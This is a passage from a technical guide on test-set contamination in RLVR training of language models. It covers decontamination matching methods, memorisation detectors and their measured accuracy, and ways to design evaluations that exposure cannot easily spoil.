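RLVR can leak the answer to a test question even though it never shows the policy a written solution. The verifier has the answer, and each reward passes on some information about it. If the correct answer is 23 and the policy reaches it in two rollouts of eight, training reinforces those two. This happens each time the prompt comes up, until the policy answers 23 nearly every time. The single-problem experiments described earlier had this effect.

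A few overlapping prompts can distort the score on a small test. The 2024 AIME set has 30 questions. If three of them are in the training data and the policy's pass rate on those three rises from 20% to 90%, its AIME score rises by 3 × 0.7/30, or 7 percentage points, without any improvement on other problems.

Removing the overlapping prompts is called decontamination. The developer lists the test sets, puts all the text into a standard form, searches for matches, reviews the doubtful ones, then removes and records the overlapping prompts.

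### List the tests and standardise the text

The list should cover every test whose results the developer will report, because a filter cannot protect a test that is missing from it. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a later family of models from the Allen Institute, the developers searched for every split of each benchmark, because they used some of the training splits for evaluation. For *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a model that detects attempts to manipulate chatbots, the developers filtered their data against only four test sets of their own. When they later checked the outside tests, 21.3% of the prompts in one and 27.1% in another overlapped with the training data.

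The search also has to cover all the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning prompts contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Even the simplest matching method would have found these copies, but the Allen Institute had concentrated its decontamination on an earlier training stage. It has since fixed the error.

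Standardising the text usually means ignoring capital letters, extra spaces and differences in LaTeX notation. Languages other than English need their own rules. For *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic model, the developers merged spelling variants of the same letters. The developer should also strip instructions added to every prompt in a dataset, such as "put your final answer in a box", because they can hide an exact match or create a false partial one. Huang and colleagues, who ranked the six mathematics datasets mentioned earlier, read 30 to 50 examples from each dataset to find such additions.

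### Matching methods and their errors

The simplest method looks for identical strings. To do this quickly, a program converts each question into a hash, a short code calculated from its text, and looks for equal codes. False matches are extremely rare, but changing one character changes the whole code. A more tolerant method counts the characters that have to be inserted or deleted to turn one string into the other:

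$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions}}{\text{combined length of the two strings}}$$

He, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset of difficult mathematics problems in *DeepMath-103K*. They searched seven training sets for copies of MATH-500 questions, using a 90% threshold, and found 223 copies in the worst set and none in their own.

Another method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. One useful measure is coverage:

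$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{test-question tokens that lie in a shared n-gram}}{\text{all tokens in the test question}}$$

Short n-grams match too much. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro developers first tried runs of four characters, which removed 92% to 96% of their candidate data. Longer n-grams produce fewer accidental matches but miss questions with small edits throughout. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, counted any shared run of 13 tokens as an overlap. In writing tasks, stock phrases still cause accidental matches, so the filter in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also requires a shared title, name or other specific reference. It removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts.

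Some programs save time by checking only every m-th n-gram, which can skip short questions. The Jais 3 developers give the condition for avoiding this, where ℓ is the length of the shortest test question in tokens:

$$m \leq \ell - n + 1$$

A ten-token question contains three runs of eight tokens, so checking every third run always includes one of them. The tool checks every tenth run by default, which could have missed 7.61% of the test entries.

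MinHash estimates the Jaccard index (used earlier to compare difficulty labels) between the sets of n-grams in two questions, here a training prompt and a test question. The program applies, say, 128 hash functions to every n-gram in a question and keeps the smallest value from each function. The probability that two questions have the same smallest value for a given function equals their Jaccard index, so the share of the 128 values that agree estimates the index. At an index of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.04. The method can understate overlap when the questions differ in length. If a prompt with 200 n-grams contains a complete test question with 50, the index is 50/200 = 0.25, although coverage of the test question is 100%.

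To find paraphrases, a program can compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a and b:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Identical texts have an embedding similarity of 1, but different problems on the same topic can also score high. *Tulu 3* reports that such problems were hard to tell from real paraphrases, so it uses n-grams instead. The scores also depend on the embedding model, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

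The most accurate approach uses these methods only to find candidates, then has a language model compare each pair. He et al. did this for DeepMath-103K, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the same approach. The table compares their rules with Tulu 3's.

| Recipe | How it finds candidates | When it removes a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Shared runs of 8 tokens | The prompt covers more than 50% of a test question's tokens |
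| DeepMath-103K | The 5 test questions with the most similar embeddings | Llama-3.3-70B judges any of the 5 to be the same question or a paraphrase |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Shared runs of 8 and 13 words, and embeddings of short chunks; a pair needs n-gram overlap of at least 0.5 or a cosine of at least 0.75 | Claude Opus 4.6 gives a contaminating label and a severity of at least 3 out of 4 |

The Tulu 3 developers acted only when a training set overlapped with more than 2% of a test's questions. A training set could therefore keep copies of up to ten of the 500 questions in MATH-500.

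A judge can also wrongly match questions that are only similar. He and colleagues give two examples of contamination that their method detected, and in both, the training question differs from the test question. In one, the training question asks for the largest amount that cannot be paid with coins of 3, 5 and 9 paise, which is 7. The test question uses coins of 6, 10 and 15 cents, where the answer is 29. The team reports that its raw data contained 90% of the 2024 AIME questions and 76.6% of MATH-500, but these figures are probably too high if the judge often accepted such pairs.

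### One question in four disguises

Suppose the remainder puzzle is in the test set, and a training set contains it in four forms:

- Verbatim: the same text.
- Reformatted: the same words with "Problem 12" in front and dollar signs around the numbers.
- Paraphrased: "A farmer has fewer than 100 eggs. Packed in threes, two are left over; in fives, three; in sevens, two. How many eggs are there?"
- Numbers changed: the same wording, but with remainders of 1, 2 and 3 on division by 4, 5 and 7, so that the answer is 17.

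The original has 28 words, so it contains 21 runs of eight words. The program counts each word or number as one token and ignores punctuation and dollar signs. The last row is a milder version of the fourth disguise. It changes only the final divisor, from 7 to 11, which makes the answer 68.

| Disguise | Same hash? | 8-gram coverage | Jaccard index of 8-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Yes | 100% | 1.00 |
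| Reformatted | No, because of "Problem 12" | 100% | 0.91 |
| Paraphrased | No | 0% | 0 |
| Numbers changed | No | 43% | 0.14 |
| Only the last number changed | No | 96% | 0.91 |

The Tulu 3 rule catches the reformatted version and the one with a single new number. It misses the version with more new numbers because the only long run of unchanged words is the opening twelve. Tulu 3 found that n-gram matching can catch problems in which only the numbers differ, but this depends on where the numbers are. Only an embedding search followed by a judge is likely to catch the version about eggs.

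NVIDIA's developers ran a larger test of this kind, disguising every question from two benchmarks in 13 ways. Their full set of methods found all the verbatim copies, 93% to 97% of the paraphrases and 79% to 95% of the translations, but only 65% to 74% of the questions rewritten in a more general form. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the judge alone found 87.5% of the disguised questions, embeddings 61.2% and n-grams 26.3%.

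The judge flagged only one of 12,763 questions that were not copies. But these questions came from other benchmarks, so the result does not measure how often the judge would flag a legitimate problem that closely resembles a test question.

### What stricter matching costs

Xin (2026) studied such problems in *What Should We Remove?* by applying eight removal rules to 16 mathematics training sets and six benchmarks. Two reviewers who could not see the similarity scores labelled 594 pairs of training and test questions, and a third review settled their disagreements. The table gives results for the 146 pairs that Xin held out when choosing thresholds.

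| Rule | Removals that were correct | Overlaps found | Prompts removed out of 1,673,514 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match, 13-gram coverage of at least 0.5 or Jaccard index of at least 0.7 | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
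| Language-model judge for unclear pairs | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

The first two columns are estimates weighted to represent all the candidate pairs. "Overlaps found" leaves out overlaps that every search method missed, so the true shares are probably lower. On the other 448 pairs, only 5% to 22% of removals by the n-gram and cosine rules were correct, compared with 95% for the judge. No cosine threshold came close to Xin's target of 90%.

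Xin also checked individual prompts against all their possible matches. At a cosine threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled removals were mistakes. If that share held for all removals, the rule would discard about 14,000 usable problems, less than 1% of the pool. A developer with plenty of data and no budget for a judge could accept that loss, since a prompt is easier to replace than a compromised test. The loss would matter more in a small set of competition problems, many of which resemble test questions.

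### Whether changed numbers count as contamination

Xin's reviewers did not count a problem with new numbers and a new answer as contamination, which is one reason the cosine rules did so badly. The Tulu 3 developers did count such problems. NVIDIA's judge has a label for problems that need the same method with different numbers, and removes them only if it rates the unfair advantage as severe.

A training prompt can give away the answer to a test problem even when the numbers differ. Huang and colleagues found a problem in Big-Math, the dataset by Albalak and colleagues, about a game on a row of nine cells that ends with the number 2ⁿ in one cell. The reference answer is a formula for the largest possible number of moves in terms of n. The benchmark IMO-AnswerBench has the same game with n = 40 and a distracting sentence about a genie. Putting 40 into the formula gives the benchmark's answer,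 200,293,447. In contrast, knowing that the answer to the first remainder puzzle is 17 does not help the policy find 23, though practice on that puzzle may have taught it how to work out the answer.

To measure how much this kind of practice helps, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the questions in a benchmark, either as exact copies or rewritten, and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, so practice on similar questions helped about as much as practice on the test questions. When rewritten questions made up only about four in 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

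Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, which suggests that the model learned to handle one type of question rather than to reason better in general. The comparison is weak for MuSR because the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark throughout. The team also used worked solutions from a stronger model, so the effect of RLVR alone could be smaller or larger.

A reasonable rule is to remove a prompt if its answer, or a step in its solution, gives away the test answer, and to keep it if the policy would still have to work out the test answer. This rule would remove the game and keep the puzzle with the answer 17. It is too lenient for a benchmark built from only a few templates, such as ZebraLogic. For such a benchmark, the developer should either remove every prompt that uses the same templates or report that the model has practised that type of question.

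### How leaks spread between datasets

Many training sets draw on the same collections, so one contaminated collection can affect them all. In an audit they call ATLAS, Huang and colleagues traced 1,450,827 problems through public datasets and found that nearly all came from 20 original sources. They hashed every question and looked it up in the datasets in order of release. For questions without an exact match, they searched by embedding and checked the results by hand. They kept adding older collections until less than 1% of the questions had no known origin.

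The team then compared the datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked problems with a similarity of at least 90%. Many differed from the test question only in formatting. The team found further leaks at around 80% similarity, especially among multiple-choice questions rewritten as open-ended ones. Rewriting a question to make it harder to guess can therefore hide it from a filter, so the developer should check both the original and the rewrite.

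Some training sets include whole benchmarks. Big-Math contains 2,996 problems from HARP and 2,478 from Omni-MATH, both of which researchers also use as tests. Albalak and colleagues checked for overlap with only 500 test problems from MATH and 500 from Omni-MATH, by comparing the text with spaces removed. Their string matching removed 4,229 problems, but these were mostly duplicates shared by three of their own training collections, so this number is a poor measure of test leaks. A model trained on Big-Math has already practiced on some Omni-MATH problems, so its score on the whole benchmark would partly reflect that practice.

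Huang and colleagues removed 36,148 prompts, while Xin's most accurate rule removed only 1,314 from a slightly larger pool. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of benchmarks, because Huang and colleagues included the ones that some training sets copy in full and Xin did not. Huang and colleagues' similarity threshold may also have flagged problems that a judge would not count as leaks. A count of leaks is therefore hard to interpret without the list of tests and the matching rule.

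Removing leaked problems does not seem to make training worse. Huang and colleagues trained two models on the original and decontaminated versions of two datasets, and average accuracy was 0.2 to 1.7 points higher with the decontaminated version in all four comparisons. They suggest that leaked problems may be noisy or hard to learn from. The gains could also be due to chance, since the paper gives two different averages, 29.3% and 29.6%, for the same model and decontaminated dataset. The runs also made only about two to four passes through the data, which may be too few for leaked problems to inflate the scores much.

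### Date cut-offs and shared repositories

Another safeguard is to test the model on questions published after the training data was collected. This works well for newly written competition problems, but a new benchmark can reuse old ones. He et al. filtered DeepMath-103K against 14 benchmarks, yet Huang et al. found that it shares a question with BeyondAIME, which was released later. Both versions ask about the same 1,997 real numbers and have the same answer, 189,548. What matters is when the problem first appeared anywhere, which can be much earlier than the release of the dataset or the benchmark.

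Programming tasks can overlap even if their descriptions have nothing in common. Suppose a test task is to fix a bug that programmers repaired in March, and a training task starts from the same project's code from June. The training environment contains the repaired code, and the agent may read it while working on something else. The filters for Tmax and Nemotron 3.5 compare only task descriptions, so they would miss this. The safest remedy is to exclude every repository that appears in the tests. If that removes too much, the developer can keep only training tasks whose code is older than the earliest test task from the same repository, although the agent will still become familiar with the project.

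Comparing task descriptions catches direct copies. NVIDIA's developers found Terminal-Bench tasks almost word for word in their reinforcement-learning prompts, with different file paths and extra setup instructions.

Decontamination may be impractical for very simple programming tests, and switching to a harder test is a better solution than using a stricter filter. Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data, and of about 76% of the problems in a harder set from the competition site CodeForces. Published filters, including the 13-gram rule, each removed at most 6.5% of these equivalents. One MBPP problem asks for code to flatten a nested list, a common exercise that any large collection of Python code is likely to contain.

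### Remove duplicates and keep a record

The same matching methods find duplicates within the training set. A problem that appears five times gets five times as much practice, and the copies may have different reference answers. Albalak et al. used MinHash with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.7 within the larger collections, then removed problems with a cosine similarity above 0.5 across the whole pool. They chose this low threshold so that no duplicates would remain, and accepted that it would also group some different problems together. He et al. used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.98 to count how many problems DeepMath-103K shared with other datasets, where a low threshold would have inflated the count.

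Decontamination should come before deduplication. If a training set contains both the verbatim remainder puzzle and the version with eggs, deduplicating first might leave only the egg version, which an n-gram filter cannot detect. If the developer searches for test questions first, the search finds the verbatim copy, and the developer can remove it along with all its duplicates.

The record should include the tests and their versions, the matching rule, the embedding model and the number of prompts removed for each test. *K2-Horizon* also logged the file and line of every match. It searched for overlaps with 208 benchmarks but removed only those with the 18 whose results it reports, so anyone using one of the other 190 can check the log before trusting the score.

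## Look for test exposure that prompt filters miss

A developer can remove every prompt that overlaps with the test and still report an inflated score, because the starting model may have been trained on the test questions before RLVR began. Pretraining uses text from the web, including pages that list benchmark questions with their solutions, and fine-tuning can add worked solutions to the same questions. If one of those pages contained the remainder puzzle, the policy may output 23 from memory.

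Test questions seen at these earlier stages can raise scores more than test questions in the RL prompts. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first by fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions and then with GRPO. Adding half the questions from six benchmarks to the fine-tuning data raised the average score on those benchmarks from 38.4% to 47.2%. When the questions were only in the GRPO prompts, the final model scored 39.7%, compared with 40.5% for a model trained only on clean data. The GRPO runs were short, so more repetition might have raised the score.

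### Cutting test questions short

You can look for memorised questions by showing the model the beginning of each one and checking whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showing models the first 60% of each question and always taking the most likely next token. The table gives the share of questions each model completed word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
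|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| American Mathematics Competitions | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after both models, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. A model can rarely work out an answer when two-fifths of the question is missing, so the MATH-500 result is strong evidence that the Qwen model had seen many of those questions, probably with their solutions. Wu and colleagues found similar signs in the later Qwen3 models.

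The result depends on how much of the question the model is shown. Given the first 80%, Llama completed the wording of 10% of the AIME 2025 questions, which are newer than the model. Competition questions often end in stock wording, so a model can complete some it has never seen. A developer should therefore always run the same test on questions the model cannot have seen.

A low completion rate does not rule out exposure. The model may have been trained on a paraphrase, or on solutions without learning to reproduce the questions.

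### Freshly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues suspected that this exposure explained the MATH-500 gains that Shao and colleagues had found with wrong and random rewards. To test this on problems that no model could have memorised, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They called the dataset RandomCalculation.

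Many of the answers have long decimals, so a pass/fail reward would nearly always be 0. The team used a graded reward instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\varepsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here, a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.5 scores 0.75 and an answer of 8,596 scores just under 0.5.

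The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step problems and 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for testing. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards and rewards for the model's most common wrong answer produced small, unstable gains or none, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

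Memorisation therefore accounts well for the smaller gains from wrong rewards on new problems. But besides changing the model's exposure to the test, this experiment replaced competition problems with bare arithmetic, and pass/fail rewards with graded ones. A general habit such as reasoning in Python code could help on MATH-500 but be nearly useless for arithmetic with long decimals when the model cannot run the code. Newly written problems in the style of MATH-500 would better distinguish memorisation from such a habit.

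Formatting also explains part of the apparent gain from RLVR. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower on MATH-500 when its input includes a chat template, the markers that present text as a conversation. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it already had without the template. A developer should therefore test the starting model with and without the template before crediting RLVR with an improvement.

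Wu and colleagues also suggest how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. If GRPO's clipping limits a token's new probability to within 20% of its old one, a token at 0.5 can move to between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping only restricts decreases. Random rewards would then tend to strengthen whatever the model is already nearly sure of, including memorised answers. Other researchers consider this effect too small to provide a signal, as noted in the earlier discussion of wrong labels.

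### Why RLVR hides the usual signs

Most tests for memorised text use likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the text. A common measure is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

where p_t is the probability the model gave to the t-th of T tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token had a probability of 0.9, it is 1.11. Pretraining and fine-tuning raise the probability of particular stored texts, so an unusually low perplexity suggests that the model trained on the text.

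RLVR instead rewards text that the policy wrote itself. An outside auditor has the puzzle and its answer, 23, but not the rollouts that earned rewards, so the auditor can only measure new responses. RLVR tends to make the model more confident in those responses, even on questions it wasn't trained on. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, found that RLVR on test questions can change a model's behaviour on those questions without improving likelihood-based detection.

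Researchers evaluate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen question the model trained on a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. If two trained-on questions score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unseen ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the detector ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 75%.

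Wang and colleagues used this measure to compare ten detectors on the model they had fine-tuned on half of each benchmark. The other half supplied the unseen questions, so both groups came from the same source. They sampled eight responses to each question, averaged each detector's scores, and repeated the test after training the model with GRPO on clean prompts.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC before GRPO | AUROC after GRPO |
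|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Likelihood relative to a reference model, assuming access to similar training data | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Loss | Average likelihood of all tokens | 75.5% | 61.3% |
| Min-K% | Likelihood of the least likely tokens | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Max-K% | Likelihood of the most likely tokens | 69.8% | 52.3% |
| Ref | Likelihood relative to another model | 65.5% | 60.1% |
| CDD | Similarity of repeated responses | 55.8% | 55.3% |
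| Zlib | Likelihood relative to the text's compressed size | 53.4% | 48.1% |
| Verbatim | Ability to reproduce the question's text | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| Neighbor | Likelihood relative to slightly altered text | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Min-K%++ | Min-K% with normalised probabilities | 49.6% | 43.6% |

The Ref figure after GRPO is the mean of the six benchmark scores, which differs from the published average. Five of the ten detectors were already close to chance before GRPO, so the important result is the decline of the other five. After a longer run of 156 steps, Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% were also close to chance.

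After GRPO, the signs of contamination had faded, but the contaminated model still averaged 45.6%, about 5 points more than the model trained on clean data throughout. Further training does not always remove the signs, since four more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination.

Wang and colleagues attribute the concealment to clipping. They argue that the policy's correct answers vary more on unseen questions than on trained-on ones, and that clipping limits the influence of the most unusual answers. Training then strengthens the typical answers, and the model's confidence on unseen questions catches up with its confidence on trained-on ones. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, but an experiment supports the argument. GRPO reduced the Loss detector's AUROC by 14.2 points with clipping and by 2.2 points without it. However, runs that became unstable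 stopped early, which may have preserved some of the signal.

Contamination can also escape detection without any later RLVR. As the last stage of training, the team fine-tuned four existing reasoning models on half of each benchmark, with worked solutions. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rose from an average score of 48.4% to 60.1%. No detector averaged more than 66% AUROC on any of the four models, because the models' confidence rose almost as much on the half left out of the fine-tuning.

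### Detectors built for RLVR

Three newer methods look for changes in how a model reasons about or represents a question, rather than relying on the likelihood of a stored text.

Self-Critique, from Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, asks the model for a solution, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. If the model trained on the question, it may keep following the path that earned rewards. The method records the entropy of each token in both responses, giving two sequences, E₁ and E₂, with lengths T₁ and T₂, and calculates

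$$\text{score} = \cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\min(T_1,T_2)}{\max(T_1,T_2)}$$

after adding zeros to the shorter sequence. A high score suggests exposure. The test set mixed half of the AIME 2024 and 2025 questions into a large training set and also used two kinds of generated logic puzzle. The average AUROC was 70% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 64% for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. The auditor needs token probabilities, but the few most likely tokens at each step are enough. A question with only one natural solution could get a high score even if the model had never seen it. The method also works less well on questions that the model probably saw in pretraining. Each AIME test compared only 15 trained-on questions with 15 others, so the standard error of an AUROC near 72% is about 9 points.

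*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces Min-kNN Distance, a method that checks whether a model's responses to a question are unusually similar. It samples 32 responses and finds each one's distance from its nearest neighbour. The distance is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Changing "x = 23" to "x = 28" takes one edit in six characters, a distance of 0.17. The score is the average of the ten smallest distances, and a low score suggests exposure. The average AUROC across eight models was 70%, and paraphrasing the questions barely changed the result for the one model tested that way. The method needs only sampled responses, so it can work on models available only through an ordinary interface.

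For four of those models, however, the trained-on questions came from the RLVR data and the unseen ones from AIME, BeyondAIME, Omni-MATH and MATH-500. Responses to the unseen questions might have varied more simply because those questions were harder, if they were. RLVR also makes responses to unseen questions more alike. Between steps 50 and 200 of one run, the number of recurring three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning rose from 856 to 4,673 on trained-on questions and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones. A low distance can therefore occur even on a question the model didn't train on, and only a comparison with similar unseen questions can show whether it is unusual.

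*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates from the text. The auditor blanks out key information in a question and in several similar questions. LaRA then measures how far the original question's representation moves compared with the others, whether it moves in the same direction, and how much it varies when the blanked question is paraphrased. It combines these measurements across all layers into one score. The test compared 30 competition-level questions from each model's training data with 30 questions from AIME 2026. AUROC was 80% for LIMR, but 63% for Eurus and 54% for an Olmo model. The auditor needs the model's weights and a set of questions known to be clean.

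All the unseen questions came from AIME 2026, so LaRA may have partly detected differences in source, style or year. Gwak and colleagues also continued training on the same 30 questions, which should have strengthened any sign of exposure. The AUROC for Eurus rose to 68% after one more epoch and 70% after two, but for LIMR it fell from 80% to 72% and then rose to 81%. The small sample could explain these changes, but they do not show a clear effect of additional exposure.

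Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) provide a harder test in *WildTrace* by removing such differences. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and 170,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. Before each stage, they randomly set aside 250 examples from each of four kinds of task, then compared these with 250 that the model trained on. No detection method averaged more than 52.9% across the three stages.

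The next table gives the results for the newer methods. The *WildTrace* figures are averages over the four tasks after reinforcement learning, and ranges show results for different models.

| Test | Self-Critique | Min-kNN Distance | LaRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 64–70% | – | – |
| Zhang, Yue and colleagues | 51% | 70% | – |
| Gwak and colleagues | 42–70% | – | 54–80% |
| *WildTrace* | 50% | 51% | – |

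Self-Critique and Min-kNN Distance each did best in the study that introduced it. In *WildTrace*, Min-kNN Distance reached 57.1% on mathematics, which may be a weak but real signal, but it did no better than guessing on the other three tasks. Large, varied training sets probably leave a weaker trace of each question than small sets used repeatedly. In a related fine-tuning experiment, Min-K% averaged 80% AUROC after training on 10,000 examples and 50% after training on 100,000.

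*WildTrace* also shows that comparing mismatched questions can be very misleading. A perplexity-based detector separated general questions from coding questions with an AUROC of 90.8%, although the model had trained on neither set. An auditor can check for this by running the detector on two groups of unseen questions that differ in the same way as the groups under test. If the detector separates them, it is picking up something other than exposure.

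Even the best of these results would not justify concluding that a model trained on a particular question. LaRA caught 46% of the questions LIMR had trained on, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen questions. If 15 questions in a test of 500 had leaked, LaRA would flag about seven of them at those rates, along with about 24 clean questions.

### Near-duplicates can raise the whole test

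All of these detectors rely on a model responding differently to questions it trained on and questions it hasn't seen. Training on near-duplicates can remove that difference by improving performance on both. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points on that half and 7 on the other. On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies of half the puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 on the rest.

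Practice on the same kind of task seems to matter more than a shared topic. Fine-tuning on the texts whose embeddings were closest to those of MuSR questions, none of which were duplicates, barely changed the MuSR score. Rewritten MuSR questions had raised the score even when they were rare in the training data.

A developer cannot prevent this by cleaning only the RLVR prompts. The MBPP equivalents mentioned earlier appeared in every Olmo 3 training set that Spiesberger and colleagues searched, including a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They found equivalents more often for easy CodeForces problems than for hard ones, which is another reason to prefer harder tests.

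### Choose tests that exposure cannot easily spoil

No detector can reliably show that a model hasn't seen the test questions, so the evaluation itself has to limit the effect of exposure. The date cut-off described earlier has to cover every stage of training, including any solutions from a teacher model. New competitions often have few questions. With 30 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 9 points, so a developer should combine several competitions before interpreting a small gain.

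It also helps to report the gain on an old test next to the gain on a new one, using the same starting model. If RLVR adds 20 points on MATH-500 and 2 on new problems of similar difficulty, exposure is a likely explanation. If the new problems are much harder, the smaller gain may be due to their difficulty.

A developer can easily generate thousands of new questions. For the remainder puzzle, a program could choose new divisors and remainders for every evaluation and calculate the answer. The model cannot recall these answers, but practice on the template can still raise its score, so the developer should include problems from a generator that wasn't used in training.

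A private test keeps its questions and answers off the web, but running a hosted model on it sends the questions to the company that operates the model. The test's owner needs either a reliable promise that the company will not train on the questions or a copy of the model to run locally. Outsiders also cannot check a private test for wrong reference answers, so the owner could publish old questions as new ones replace them.

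Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. An auditor could then test the fine-tuned model before RLVR makes test exposure harder to detect. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, LiRA's AUROC at that earlier stage was 89.1%.

A claim about a training method should also hold for more than one family of models, as Wu and colleagues advise. The Llama models did not gain from random rewards, which was an early sign that the Qwen model's gains depended on its earlier training. But a difference between families does not prove contamination, because one may be better at mathematics. On the generated arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never beat the best of its 16 initial attempts, even with correct rewards. Two families may also have learned from the same web pages. Adding a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, helps because anyone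 can search that data for the test questions.

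## Combine the checks and audit the finished set

A developer who looks only at the pass rate can mistake one fault in a prompt for another, or miss the fault.

| Fault | Measured pass rate | What the prompt seems to be |
|---|---|---|
| Four-option question that the policy cannot solve | About 25% | Hard but useful |
| Test question that the policy has memorised | Near 100% | Easy |
| Wrong reference answer that the policy never gives | 0% | Too hard |
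| Wrong reference answer that the policy sometimes gives | Low or middling | Useful |
| Verifier that rejects some correct answers | Below the true rate | Harder than it is |

A difficulty filter rarely removes questions with the first fault, because lucky guesses give them mixed results.

The difficulty filter removes a test question that the starting model has fully memorised, but a partly memorised one may have a pass rate of 60% and stay in the set. The removed questions are also evidence that the model was exposed to the test, so a developer who searches for test overlap only after filtering will find fewer matches and can more easily miss that exposure.

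### Errors collect among the hardest prompts

Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts have wrong reference answers that the policy never gives, and the policy also never solves 10% of the other 950. It then never solves 145 prompts, and 34% of them have wrong references, compared with 5% of the whole set. If training cuts that 10% to 2%, 69 unsolved prompts remain, and 72% of them have wrong references. Favoring the hardest prompts therefore becomes riskier as the policy improves.

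In *LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026), a model writes its own questions about sets of long documents and then answers each one several times. Wan and Chen inspected the questions that the model always failed and found them "frequently defective", though they give no count. In some cases, two documents gave conflicting values for the same fact. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that problems a strong model always fails are often ambiguous or mislabelled. It also found wrong labels among problems where a weak model always matches the stored answer, so a perfect pass rate does not prove that the stored answer is right.

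*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks. Each task gives the agent a description of a fault, and hidden tests decide the reward. Two language models looked for tests that required something the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. The models then wrote alternative repairs that followed the description and ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed if its tests rejected a reasonable repair.

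In a training set of 512 tasks, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The models' judgments of what counts as a "reasonable" repair are open to dispute, but the shares were still 68% and 13% when the team counted only the flaws that both models confirmed.

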